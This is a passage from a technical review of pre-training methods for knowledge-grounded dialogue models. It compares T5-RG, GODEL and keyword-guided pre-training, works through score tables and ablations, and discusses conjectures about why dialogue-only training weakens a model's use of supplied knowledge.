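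Peng and colleagues measured the finished models' knowledge use with "knowledge F1", the word overlap between a reply and the gold sentences. On the two Wizard tasks combined, T5-base scored 62.34 and the corresponding GODEL scored 62.74, which is practically no change. The separate scores, all after few-shot fine-tuning, show a very different result for GPT-3.

| Starting model | Wizard of Wikipedia, before → after GODEL's extra stages | Wizard of the Internet, before → after |
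|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 77.3 → 77.5 | 32.6 → 33.3 |
| T5-large | 79.5 → 76.9 | 31.0 → 35.9 |
| GPT-3 | 22.0 → 41.1 | 11.5 → 21.0 |

T5 had little room to improve on Wizard of Wikipedia because it was already copying most of the knowledge sentence. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether knowledge F1 is a suitable measure for such tasks. Plain T5-base's score fell from 77.3 to 72.2 when they fine-tuned it on the whole dataset instead of 50 dialogues, presumably because more examples of human replies taught it to paraphrase as the human wizards had. In a more extreme case, Li and colleagues found that T5, before any fine-tuning, had a higher knowledge F1 than their own model because it repeated words from the knowledge in replies that were otherwise gibberish.

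GPT-3 is therefore the more informative case. Its overlap with the gold sentence nearly doubled on both tasks, and its F1 against the human reply rose from 20.9 to 31.0 on Wizard of Wikipedia, so it was not merely copying at the expense of the conversation. However, the comparison covers the Reddit and grounded stages together, so it does not isolate the effect of the Reddit stage on GPT-3.

DialoGPT, which had only the Reddit stage, did far worse. After 50 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, the 345-million-weight version had a knowledge F1 of 10.5. This is weak evidence that the model ignored its knowledge, because its BLEU score of 0.71 shows that it had hardly learned to produce suitable replies at all. DialoGPT also descends from GPT-2 rather than T5, and the GPT family copies less. GPT-3, with 500 times as many weights, had a knowledge F1 of only 22.0.

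GPT-2 itself is a fairer comparison. In *Exploring Prompt-based Few-shot Learning for Grounded Dialog Generation*, Zheng and Huang (2021) fine-tuned several models on 50 examples from each of three grounded tasks. They added labels or short descriptions to the input to mark which part was knowledge and which was conversation. With these additions, GPT-2 and T5 outperformed DialoGPT and BlenderBot, which did not benefit from the labels. That fits the idea that training on replies alone makes a model slower to learn what a new kind of input is for.

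The disadvantage does not seem to last. After fine-tuning on all of Wizard of Wikipedia, DialoGPT's knowledge F1 in the GODEL experiments rose to 57.1. *FaithDial*, also using the full dataset, reports that DialoGPT's replies overlapped more with the knowledge than GPT-2's did (53.5 against 47.7).

The benefit of GODEL's grounded stage also shrinks with more data. With full fine-tuning, T5-base had an F1 score of 48.38 against the human reply, and GODEL had 48.87. GODEL still had a higher success rate on MultiWOZ, at 83.0 compared with 74.5 for T5.

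### Two meanings of "utility"

Peng and colleagues use "utility" to mean how useful people judge a reply to be. They showed crowd workers pairs of replies and asked which was more useful, particularly for achieving the user's goal. Over 4,137 examples, the workers preferred GODEL 47.8% of the time and T5 29.7%, and called the rest ties. The margin was widest on MultiWOZ, at 62.8% to 20.4%, and much narrower on Wizard of Wikipedia, at 37.3% to 29.4%. Agreement between the workers was low.

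Usefulness in this sense differs from Zhu and colleagues' knowledge utility. In the example the workers saw, a user wants an expensive Chinese restaurant in the centre of town. One reply says that Peony Kitchen is an expensive Chinese restaurant. The other suggests Peony Kitchen and offers to book a table or give the address. Both name the restaurant, but under the instructions the second counts as more useful because it is more proactive. A model could win many such comparisons without using any more of the knowledge.

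The automatic scores from the two papers are not comparable either. With 50 dialogues from Wizard of Wikipedia, plain T5-base scores 77.3 in one paper and 17.1 in the other. Much of that gap arises because the two teams compare the reply with different texts. Suppose a reply has ten content words, all copied from the knowledge. Its F1 is 20/25, or 0.80, against a gold sentence of 15 content words, but 20/70, or 0.29, against a passage of 60, as in Zhu and colleagues' test.

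Zhu and colleagues also tested GODEL with their own measure, knowledge utility. On MultiWOZ, GODEL scored 82.4 with 100 dialogues and 88.3 with 200, within half a point of plain T5 both times, whereas T5-RG scored six or seven points lower. GODEL was trained on far more Reddit conversation than T5-RG, so training on a large amount of ungrounded dialogue does not permanently harm a model's use of knowledge if grounded training follows it.

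The results on Wizard of Wikipedia are less consistent. With 50 dialogues, GODEL scored 6.8, nearly as low as T5-RG and well below plain T5. With 200, it scored 13.6 and T5 scored 9.7. The grounded stage had included millions of examples with supporting text, but it did not prevent the low score with 50 dialogues.

### A separate component for knowledge

Another way to use ungrounded conversations is to keep them away from the part of the model that handles knowledge. *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* describes such a design, from two years before GODEL. One encoder reads the dialogue history and another reads the documents. Three components can then propose the next word: a language model that looks only at the reply so far, a context processor that also looks at the history, and a knowledge processor that looks at the documents. A "decoding manager" chooses between them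 at every word:

P(next word) = π₁ P(word | reply so far) + π₂ P(word | reply so far, history) + π₃ P(word | reply so far, knowledge)

When the model generates a reply, one of the three weights π is 1 and the others are 0.

The researchers trained the language model and the parts that process the history on 15 million Reddit examples, and the document encoder on the opening paragraphs of about five million Wikipedia articles. They then froze these parts, which hold 95% of the model's weights, and trained only the knowledge processor and the manager on grounded dialogues. The model therefore learned when to consult the documents entirely from conversations that came with documents, and the Reddit training could not teach it to ignore them. In T5-RG, by contrast, the same weights process both the history and the knowledge.

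The separated model, trained on an eighth of the Wizard of Wikipedia data (about 2,300 dialogues), had an F1 of 16.0 against human replies on unfamiliar topics. Two earlier systems trained on all the data scored 14.3 and 11.4. Human judges rated the relevance of the separated model's knowledge at 1.25 out of 2, compared with 0.46 and 0.71 for the earlier systems. Its knowledge processor produced 56% of the words in its replies, and removing this component harmed performance more than removing either of the other two. In one conversation, a user names Guns N' Roses as their favourite band. One earlier system answers that "they are a great band". The separated model agrees with the user and adds that the band comes from Los Angeles and has released six studio albums, both of which are in the supplied text.

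Neither of the earlier systems had any pre-training, so the researchers also pre-trained one of them on the same Reddit and Wikipedia data. That system, which mixes history and knowledge in shared parts, still did much worse than the separated model. Fine-tuning all the weights of their own model, instead of freezing most of them, helped when they had more than half of the training data but hurt when they had little, especially on unfamiliar topics. T5-RG's fine-tuning was the riskier kind, since all its weights could change and it had at most 200 dialogues to learn from.

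Separation has drawbacks. With the full training set, on familiar topics, the separated model did better without pre-training than with it, perhaps because so little of the pre-trained version could adapt to the new data. In *A Three-Stage Learning Framework for Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue that keeping the parts fully separate in pre-training also makes it hard to join them with only a few examples. They added a middle stage much like GODEL's grounded one. For each of about 100,000 Reddit replies, they found the most similar Wikipedia sentence, mixed it with 39 random sentences, and trained the whole model to produce the reply from the dialogue history and this pseudo-knowledge.

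Without the middle stage, their model's results with little data dropped sharply. Some of that drop is particular to their design, which inserts a new knowledge module into a pre-trained model and needs data to make the two work together. But they also applied the middle stage to an ordinary BART, which has no separate knowledge component and reads history and knowledge as one string, as T5 does. Its results with little grounded data improved significantly.

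## What the training objective rewards

Zhu and colleagues attribute T5-RG's worse results to the model having learned to answer from the dialogue history. Part of this explanation follows from the loss function, but the rest is conjecture.

### The value of the facts

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about which reply comes next. It is the average of −log P over the possible replies, and no model can push its average loss below it. That minimum is H(reply | history) when the input contains only the history, and H(reply | history, knowledge) when it also contains the facts. The difference is the most that a model can gain by reading them:

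value of the knowledge = H(reply | history) − H(reply | history, knowledge)

Suppose a reply must name one of four hotels, and the facts specify which. Reading them removes all the uncertainty. If the history leaves the hotels equally likely, reading saves ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If the history makes one hotel 70% likely and the others 10% each, it saves

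−0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.94 nats

This figure is an average. The facts reduce the loss by 0.36 nats when the reply names the favourite and by 2.30 nats when it names one of the other three hotels, so they matter most when the conversation suggests the wrong hotel.

Response-generation training cannot reward a model for using the facts, because the facts are not in the input. In the uneven case, where some hotels are more likely than others, it can reward the model for learning the odds. A model that starts by treating the hotels as equally likely has an average loss of 1.39, and learning the true odds lowers this to 0.94. Further training on the dialogue history cannot lower the loss below 0.94.

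T5-RG's loss was steadiest on MultiWOZ, where a hotel's name or phone number can seldom be predicted from the history. This is hard to explain by how well the model predicts from the history. Better prediction does reduce the benefit of using the facts, from 1.39 nats to 0.94, but that effect should be weakest on MultiWOZ.

### Gaining no skill and losing one

The reasoning so far explains why T5-RG didn't get better at reading facts, but not why it became worse at this than the original T5. Training doesn't remove a skill merely because nothing rewards it, so T5-RG could have kept whatever ability T5 had through all 22,000 updates. Since it got worse, the changes that helped it predict conversation must have damaged something that reading relied on.

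*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) proves that this can happen in a very simple model with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that relates parts of the input to one another. The model predicts a number y = θᵀx + noise, where θ differs between tasks. When its input includes worked examples, the model can infer θ from them, so the examples play a role similar to supplied facts.

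After pre-training with examples, the model's error given many examples approaches σ², the variance of the noise, which is the best possible. Without examples it can only predict zero, and its error on a task θ₀ is σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀, where Σ describes the spread of the inputs. Lee and colleagues then consider further training on θ₀ with no examples in the input:

| Weights trained | Error without examples | Error with many examples |
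|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained model) | σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ | σ² |
| All attention weights | σ² | σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ |
| Value matrix only | σ² + 2θ₀ᵀΣθ₀/(d + 4) | σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀/(d + 4)² |

Training all the weights makes the model do as badly when given examples as if it had predicted zero, even on the task it has just learned. Training only the value matrix, which determines what the layer takes from the parts of the input it attends to, does almost no harm. With 20 input dimensions (d = 20), the error rises by less than 0.2% of the distance from best to worst.

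Neither kind of training rewards using examples, but only one destroys the model's ability to do so. The missing reward is therefore not enough to explain the damage, and which weights change also matters. However, the proof describes the weights that minimise the training loss, not the weights reached after a limited run. T5-RG also had 50 to 200 grounded dialogues to help it recover.

The damage in T5-RG may have been a lost ability to copy from the input, unfamiliarity with the written-out facts, or a tendency toward generic replies that persisted through fine-tuning. These are conjectures, and more than one could be true.

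### Lost copying

T5 did have relevant skills to lose. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) trained the released models on a mixture of unlabelled text and supervised tasks. For the 60-million-parameter model, they weighted the unlabelled text as if it contained 710,000 examples and two of the translation tasks as if each contained a million, so most of that model's training examples came from supervised tasks.

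Microsoft's *t5 base*, which describes the 220-million-parameter model, lists three sets of questions about passages among those tasks. Only ReCoRD requires copying, because the model fills a gap in a statement about a news article with a name from the article. For BoolQ the model answers yes or no, and for MultiRC it judges whether a proposed answer is correct.

T5's ability to use a passage may not depend much on the supervised tasks in its pre-training, though. Raffel and colleagues also trained a comparable model on about the same amount of text without those tasks, then fine-tuned it on SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from a passage. It gave the exact answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 85.4% for T5-base, but the two models also differed in other ways. These scores came after fine-tuning on the whole dataset, so the gap could be larger with only 50 dialogues.

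According to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl*, version 1.1 of T5, a later release, learned from unlabelled text only. If T5-RG lost reading skills that came from the supervised tasks, the same conversational training should do less harm to version 1.1. The architectures also differ slightly, so a fair test would compare each version's scores before and after that training.

Speakers rarely repeat a whole sentence from the previous turn, but they often repeat names, so training on conversation does not discourage all copying. On OpenDialKG, T5-RG used the supplied entities about as well as T5 or better, which also fits poorly with a general loss of copying, although some of those entities also appear in the dialogue history.

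### Facts in an unfamiliar form

T5-RG's pre-training data was all conversation. During fine-tuning, its input also included strings such as "recommend-hotel : name : Autumn House", which it may have treated as an odd dialogue turn with little bearing on the reply.

Models can specialise in a format quickly. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the answers "True" and "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of those two words, even though the prompt included a worked example. After 500 steps, it did so for more than 99% of requests to translate into German.

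Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the model could learn only the format, then compared the resulting weight updates with the normal ones. The cosine similarity between the two was near 1 at the start and fell to about 0.2 after 400 steps, so the model learned the format before the task. T5-RG trained for far longer, but conversation is much more varied than two words. The mT5 result also concerns the form of the output, not the input.

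*Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models* (He, Liu and Cho, 2019) also provides evidence about the form of the input. He, Liu and Cho pre-trained a model on 100 million sentences of news and fine-tuned it on conversations. They prompted it on 365 trending topics from 2016 and compared its answers with reference descriptions, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1.

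One version, fine-tuned on film dialogue with news mixed in, scored 0.396 when the prompts were conversational ("please tell me about X") and 0.212 when they read like news ("here's some news about X"). The weights were the same in both tests, so the wording of a prompt can evidently prevent a model from using knowledge it has stored. It might also prevent a model from using facts in the input.

The results don't support unfamiliar form as the main cause. If it were, T5-RG should have done worst with dialogue acts and triples, and best with personas and passages, which are ordinary sentences. Only the MultiWOZ results fit that pattern. T5-RG handled the triples in OpenDialKG, though they look as odd as dialogue acts, and its largest single drop came on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the knowledge is passages.

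### Generic replies

When many specific replies fit the dialogue history, a generic one can be the most probable. Suppose that at some point in a booking, 40% of clerks ask a standard question about the guest's budget, and the other 60% name one of four hotels, 15% for each hotel. A search for the most probable reply always returns the question, even though most clerks would name a hotel.

In a test by He and colleagues on telephone conversations, 34% of replies were "um - hum" when the model used beam search, which looks for high-probability replies. When they instead sampled from the 30 most probable words at each step, the most common reply made up only 8.4%. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which also favors high probabilities but picks the most probable token one step at a time.

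If the model uses the facts, naming the right hotel becomes far more probable than asking the question. The conjecture is that 50 dialogues are too few for T5-RG to learn to use them after training on millions of conversations without facts. This fits the results on Wizard of Wikipedia, where T5-RG started far behind and caught up with more data. It fits the MultiWOZ results less well, because T5-RG already expressed most of the required details there, and its disadvantage barely narrowed between 100 and 200 dialogues.

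He and colleagues also tested how much their models relied on the conversation history. They shuffled the words of the history, or dropped 30% of them, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A larger rise means the model relied more on the history.

| Model | Rise after shuffling | Rise after dropping words |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on news | 110% | 105% |
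| Then fine-tuned on everyday dialogues | 41% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on the same dialogues with news mixed in | 60% | 108% |
| Trained on the dialogues alone | 12% | 28% |

The news-trained model has a single pair of figures for all the datasets, so its test text may have been news. If so, part of the fall from 110% to 41% could simply reflect that a reply depends less on earlier turns than a news sentence does on the sentences before it. The two fine-tuned models are easier to compare because they were tested on the same dialogues. Mixing in old data made the model considerably more sensitive to its input. The benefit was smaller on telephone conversations, where the rises were 19% and 30% with the old data and 17% and 21% without it.

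In He and colleagues' experiment, dialogue training seems to have weakened the model's use of the history too. This fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' account, in which the model attends to the history at the expense of the facts. T5-RG may likewise have become less sensitive to its whole input, but the evidence is indirect because He and colleagues left dialogue with supplied facts for future work. They also report that many replies stayed boring after the remedy, so greater sensitivity to the input does not by itself fix generic replies.

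### Wikipedia answers without the passages

WikiDialog's large share of T5-RG's training data could have discouraged the model from using the knowledge it was given, beyond just failing to reward it. WikiDialog supplied 41% of the samples. Its turns are long, averaging 18.7 tokens, so it accounts for nearly half of all the tokens T5-RG learned to produce.

In *Dialog Inpainting*, Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (2022) made these conversations from Wikipedia passages. They took up to six sentences from a passage and treated each as something its writer had said to a curious reader. A model that could see each answer wrote the reader's questions, such as "Is there anything else interesting about his guitar?"

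T5-RG had to produce the answer without the passage. The question and earlier turns narrowed it down, but the model had to recall many dates and names from its weights or guess them. For these samples, training rewarded the model for using stored knowledge in place of supplied knowledge. T5-RG went through the data only once, so it can't have memorised most of the details. It may have learned to write encyclopedia-like sentences whether or not it knew the facts.

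Training also penalises copying Wikipedia sentences from the conversation history. After the first answer in each conversation, the history contains earlier sentences from the same passage, and the correct answer is always the next sentence. This applies to about 3.7 million samples, and a model that copied an earlier sentence would almost always be wrong. Dai and colleagues faced the reverse problem when they trained a search system on the same conversations. The system could have found the right passage just by matching sentences already in the history, so they removed those sentences from the passage.

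In Wizard of Wikipedia, the input again contains Wikipedia sentences, but now the model should use them. If T5-RG had learned to treat such sentences as already said, it would avoid them, which would help explain its low score after 50 dialogues. No experiment has tested this. WikiDialog also cannot fully explain losses of this kind, because T5 got worse in the GODEL experiment after training on Reddit alone.

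*New News* (2025) reports a related effect in more recent models, which it fine-tuned on invented or recent news. As a model got better at answering questions about the news from its weights, it sometimes got worse at answering them with the news in its input. The paper calls this the "curse of overexposure" and suggests that the training harms the model's ability to learn from its input. These models were tested on the same news they were trained on, whereas T5-RG was tested on passages that were not necessarily in its training data.

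Reading a model's replies would help show why it ignores the knowledge it is given. A model with a habit of generic replies would write "That's great!", while one that had learned from WikiDialog to answer without a source would confidently give an unsupported date.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A model can score low on a skill because it has lost the skill or because it still has the skill but cannot access it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, using facts stored in a model's weights. They trained a model on two sets of fictitious people, A and B, and then on new people whose details resembled only those of B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

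Their explanation is that the facts share part of their internal representation. If α is the strength of the shared part, training on the new facts moves every old one by roughly

−α × (average error on the new facts)

The old facts shift together and keep their relative positions, so the model can retrieve them once the shift reverses. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause the lasting loss. Training only on conversation might have shifted T5's reading skills in a similar way, but Palit and colleagues studied recall rather than reading.

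A practical test would be to retrain T5-RG briefly on a few hundred of T5's old reading examples before the grounded fine-tuning. Quick recovery would mean that the skill had survived, while slow recovery would mean that the model had to learn it again. One could also repeat the response-generation training with some of T5's original data mixed in. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that training on such data greatly reduces forgetting if the model is large enough, though it tested mostly models of up to 46 million weights, a little smaller than T5-small.

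Two further tests would separate the three conjectures. The first is to rewrite the facts as a conversational turn, for example "There are nine guesthouses, and one is called Autumn House." The second is to measure how much the facts raise the probability of the human reply:

log P(human reply | history, facts) − log P(human reply | history)

With four equally likely hotels, this averages 1.39 for a model that uses the facts perfectly and 0 for one that ignores them. Inputs without facts may be unfamiliar to a model after grounded fine-tuning, so it is worth repeating the test with facts from another conversation. *Contrast Matters* (2026) uses a related probe that compares a model's predictions with random extra text and with none.

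| Conjecture | Facts rewritten as conversation | Effect of the original facts on the human reply's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lost copying | T5-RG stays behind T5 | Small |
| Unfamiliar form | T5-RG catches up | Small |
| Generic replies | T5-RG stays behind T5 | Clear, but a bland reply is still more probable |

Isolating the role of WikiDialog requires a separate comparison of three versions of T5-RG: one trained without WikiDialog, one trained with it as before, and one trained with it plus the source passage for each question. The data for the third version would be easy to prepare because *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* (2023) has already rebuilt WikiDialog with the Wikipedia page as the evidence for each answer. If adding the passage removed the loss on Wizard of Wikipedia while the questions and answers stayed the same, the cause would be the missing passage rather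 than the conversations.

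## Keyword-guided pre-training on ordinary dialogues

If T5-RG got worse because its training input contained nothing like knowledge, then adding information the model can use to that input should prevent the decline. Conversations with matching facts are expensive to collect, so Zhu and colleagues made the knowledge from the conversations. Their method, keyword-guided pre-training (KPT), finds the words in a conversation that are hardest to predict, puts some of them in the input, and trains T5 to use them to write the reply. KPT uses the same eight datasets as T5-RG and needs no annotation.

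### Choosing the keywords

A separate language model, GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights, reads the whole conversation as one string and gives every word a probability based on the text before it:

P(wᵢ | earlier turns, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

If GPT-2 splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give √(0.5 × 0.02), or 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities would make long words look surprising just because they have more tokens. The algorithm then keeps the least probable 30% of the words, leaving out stop words.

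The idea comes from work on summarising conversations. *Language Model as an Annotator* (Feng, Feng et al., 2021) used DialoGPT to predict each turn of a chat and appended the words with the highest loss to the text, assuming that unpredictable words carry the most information.

For grounded dialogue, unpredictable words have the further advantage that copying them from the input lowers the loss more. A word adds −log P to the loss, so a restaurant name with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats, while a word with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. If the name is in the input, a model that copies it avoids nearly all of the 6.9 nats.

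One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is a conversation about shooting games. The user writes, "Yes, weapons now fire projectiles instead of hit scans." (With hit scan, a shot lands the instant the player fires.) The human reply begins "But why, CoD has always been hit scan" and later includes the question "Is CoD trying to become battlefield?" CoD is *Call of Duty*, and *Battlefield* is a rival series.

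The algorithm picks five of the reply's 14 words: *CoD*, *hit*, *trying*, *become* and *battlefield*. It skips "scan", which is easy to predict after "hit", and the second "CoD", which is easier to predict than the first. It then merges neighbouring keywords, groups them by sentence and shuffles the order, which gives

CoD : hit | trying : become battlefield

This string takes the place of the grounding knowledge in the input, and the model has to produce the human reply.

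### Golden and noisy keywords

Some grounded tasks require the model to express everything it receives, and others require it to choose. KPT therefore turns each reply into two training examples:

1. For the "golden" version, put only the reply's own keywords in the input, after the label "grounded knowledge".
2. For the "noisy" version, draw a whole number from one to five and pick that many other turns of the same conversation at random, or all of them if there are fewer.
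3. Collect the keywords of those turns, and in 80% of cases add the reply's own.
4. Shuffle the groups and put them in the input after the label "all knowledge".

In the game example, the noisy string also contains "Bullet travel" from another turn.

The distractor keywords can come from turns before or after the reply. Keywords from earlier turns also appear in the dialogue history, so the model could learn to recognise many distractors by matching words. Keywords from later turns are harder to rule out because they are new words on the same topic.

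Of the noisy examples, 20% lack the reply's keywords, so the model has to answer from the history alone. These make up a tenth of all the training examples, and they train the model to ignore the supplied text when it doesn't help, which is useful on PersonaChat.

Since each reply appears twice, one pass through the data contains about 22.8 million examples. T5-KPT, the model trained this way, therefore had roughly twice as many weight updates as T5-RG.

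### Scores against T5-RG and GODEL

Zhu and colleagues applied KPT to the original T5 and to T5-RG, naming the second result T5-RG-KPT. They then fine-tuned both in the same way as the other models. The table gives mean knowledge utility for models with 220 million weights, the only size at which they could include GODEL.

| Dataset | Model | 50 dialogues | 100 dialogues | 200 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
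| MultiWOZ | T5-RG | 64.2 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| | GODEL | 69.5 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| | T5-KPT | 84.0 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| | T5-RG-KPT | 84.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| OpenDialKG | T5-RG | 52.6 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| | GODEL | 59.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| | T5-KPT | 63.6 | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| | T5-RG-KPT | 57.7 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| PersonaChat | T5-RG | 14.2 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| | GODEL | 16.0 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| | T5-KPT | 20.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
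| | T5-RG-KPT | 19.1 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5-RG | 5.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| | GODEL | 6.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| | T5-KPT | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| | T5-RG-KPT | 13.2 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

T5-KPT beats T5-RG in all 12 of these comparisons and in all 12 at the smaller size. On MultiWOZ with 50 dialogues, it scores 84.0 against 64.2, which means about 16 slot errors per 100 instead of 36. It also does better with 50 dialogues than T5-RG does with 200. Its replies also overlap more with the human replies in all 24 comparisons, so it isn't just inserting facts where they don't belong.

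The lead over GODEL is less consistent. T5-KPT scores higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only five of those gaps exceed 2.3 standard errors, roughly the threshold for significance with five draws per model. Two of the five are on MultiWOZ, two on OpenDialKG, one on Wizard of Wikipedia and none on PersonaChat. GODEL outscores T5-KPT on Wizard of Wikipedia with 200 dialogues and T5-RG-KPT on OpenDialKG with 50.

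Zhu and colleagues suggest that GODEL's grounded training data contained too few kinds of knowledge to transfer well. But KPT's training strings also use the same labels, colons and bars as the test inputs, so "CoD : hit" looks a lot like "recommend-hotel : name : Autumn House". GODEL had to learn that notation from the fine-tuning dialogues. This difference in format may explain some of KPT's lead, particularly on MultiWOZ.

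Plain T5 scores higher than T5-KPT in two of 24 comparisons, both on Wizard of Wikipedia, but neither lead passes the rough test. It scores 11.0 against 10.0 at the small size with 100 dialogues, and 17.1 against 14.0 at the base size with 50 dialogues. In the second case, T5-KPT's replies overlapped more with the human wizards' own (13.7 against 12.0), so plain T5 seems to have copied more of the passage than a good reply needed.

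### Repairing T5-RG

T5-RG-KPT was fully pre-trained on response generation before it was given any keywords. On MultiWOZ, it still scores about the same as T5-KPT with 50 and 100 dialogues, and slightly higher with 200. The drop in T5's scores caused by response-generation pre-training is therefore reversible.

On the other three tasks, T5-RG-KPT scores lower than T5-KPT in eight of nine comparisons at the base size, but higher in seven of nine at the small size. These results show no consistent sign of lasting harm and little sign of a benefit. Zhu and colleagues conclude that response-generation pre-training is unnecessary before KPT.

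We can't tell from the recovery whether T5-RG still had T5's reading skills, because 22.8 million training examples are enough to teach a model from scratch to use its input.

### What the ablations suggest about the cause

T5-KPT was pre-trained on the same conversations as T5-RG, including the WikiDialog answers that might have taught T5-RG to state facts without a source. Training on those answers did not do similar harm to T5-KPT, whose input included some of their words. After fine-tuning on 50 dialogues, T5-KPT scored 14.0 on Wizard of Wikipedia, while T5-RG scored 5.1.

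Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of words that became keywords. At zero, KPT is the same as response-generation pre-training, and at 1.0 every word except stop words is a keyword. These tests used T5-small and applied KPT after response-generation pre-training. The table averages knowledge utility over the three amounts of fine-tuning data and uses T5-RG as the zero setting.

| Keyword ratio | MultiWOZ | OpenDialKG | PersonaChat | Wizard of Wikipedia |
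|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (T5-RG) | 75.4 | 56.1 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.2 | 90.1 | 70.6 | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.4 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 94.0 | 67.4 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Plain T5, for comparison | 83.1 | 55.4 | 16.5 | 11.7 |

A keyword ratio of 0.1 is enough to raise performance on MultiWOZ from well below plain T5 to slightly above it, so the deficit on that dataset disappears once the input contains even a few usable words. The comparison between zero and 0.1 isn't perfectly controlled, because the keyword models also trained for longer than T5-RG. Zhu and colleagues did not report a T5-RG trained for the same extra time on response generation.

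Higher keyword ratios keep helping on MultiWOZ, where the dialogue acts determine nearly everything in the reply. On the other three tasks, scores peak at a ratio of 0.3. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model ignoring the dialogue history when it is given too many keywords, which would be the reverse of T5-RG's supposed fault. That is plausible, since a model that receives every content word of the reply only has to put them in order. But the evidence for the peak is weak, because much of it comes from the runs with 50 dialogues, where scores vary a lot between draws, and on PersonaChat the difference between 0.3 and 1.0 is one point.

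The choice of keywords matters less than their number. When Zhu and colleagues picked keywords at random instead of using GPT-2, the average on MultiWOZ stayed at 91.3, and on OpenDialKG it fell only from 71.1 to 70.0. Scores fell more on the two tasks that require selection, from 19.1 to 17.0 on PersonaChat and from 13.4 to 11.3 on Wizard of Wikipedia. These drops equal about half of the improvement over T5-RG on PersonaChat and two-fifths on Wizard of Wikipedia, though most of the individual gaps are within the noise. Keywords chosen by DialoGPT gave similarly mixed results.

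This suggests that T5-RG mainly lacked training on input that was useful for generating the response. Copying almost any content word from the input lowers the loss somewhat, so even random keywords train the model to use its input.

When golden and noisy keywords are tested separately, their relative benefit varies by dataset. On MultiWOZ with 50 dialogues, T5-small scores 67.2 after response-generation pre-training, 78.8 after adding only noisy keywords and 91.7 after adding only golden ones. Plain T5 scores 77.1. Noisy keywords therefore recover the loss from response-generation pre-training, while golden keywords raise the score well above plain T5, presumably because they teach the model to express everything after the label "grounded knowledge". On OpenDialKG and Wizard of Wikipedia, the two versions score within two points of each other. On PersonaChat with 50 dialogues, the golden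 version scores higher, 21.5 against 15.7, although Zhu and colleagues credit noisy keywords with more of the gain on that dataset.

The keyword experiments don't separate the possible causes inside the model. KPT trains the model to copy, to read the input format and to prefer specific replies over generic ones, so it would help whichever of these T5-RG lacked. The Wizard of Wikipedia results are the best evidence that format isn't the whole explanation. T5-KPT did much better than T5-RG there with 50 dialogues, even though the passages are full sentences, which the keyword models never saw in the knowledge part of the input during pre-training.

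*Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* describes a more direct test, using documents. The team took Reddit threads that linked to web pages, paraphrased each reply, and inserted the paraphrase into the linked page as evidence for the reply. They pre-trained one T5-base model on these pages and another on the same pages with the evidence removed. After fine-tuning on Doc2dial, a dataset with roughly 3,500 training conversations about documents, the first model found the exact supporting passage 65.8% of the time and the second 65.3%. A T5 without either kind of pre-training scored 65.6%.

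Removing the evidence thus eliminated a very small benefit and caused no clear harm. However, the evidence was not the only difference between the two models, because the first had also learned to write out the evidence before replying. The large fine-tuning set may also have hidden a bigger effect. With only 50 training examples, the complete method scored 27.4 on finding the evidence, measured by word overlap, compared with 14.8 for plain T5. With all the data, the scores were 77.3 and 76.4.

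### What human judges saw

Zhu and colleagues paid 141 crowd workers to compare replies from T5-RG-KPT with those from T5-RG and GODEL. All three models were base size and fine-tuned on 50 dialogues. For each task and comparison, the workers judged 100 pairs of replies. Three workers judged each pair, once for coherence with the conversation and once for use of the knowledge. The table shows how often they preferred each model's use of the knowledge.

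| Dataset | T5-RG-KPT against T5-RG | T5-RG-KPT against GODEL |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 50.3% to 22.7% | 46.0% to 24.0% |
| OpenDialKG | 52.3% to 39.0% | 44.7% to 40.7% |
| PersonaChat | 47.3% to 40.3% | 41.3% to 39.7% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 54.0% to 39.3% | 48.0% to 44.7% |

The comparison with T5-RG is cleaner because the two models differ only in the keyword stage. On MultiWOZ, the workers strongly preferred T5-RG-KPT's use of knowledge but found the two models about equally coherent (35.3% to 34.7%). The keyword stage evidently helped the replies convey the dialogue acts without changing how well they fitted the conversation.

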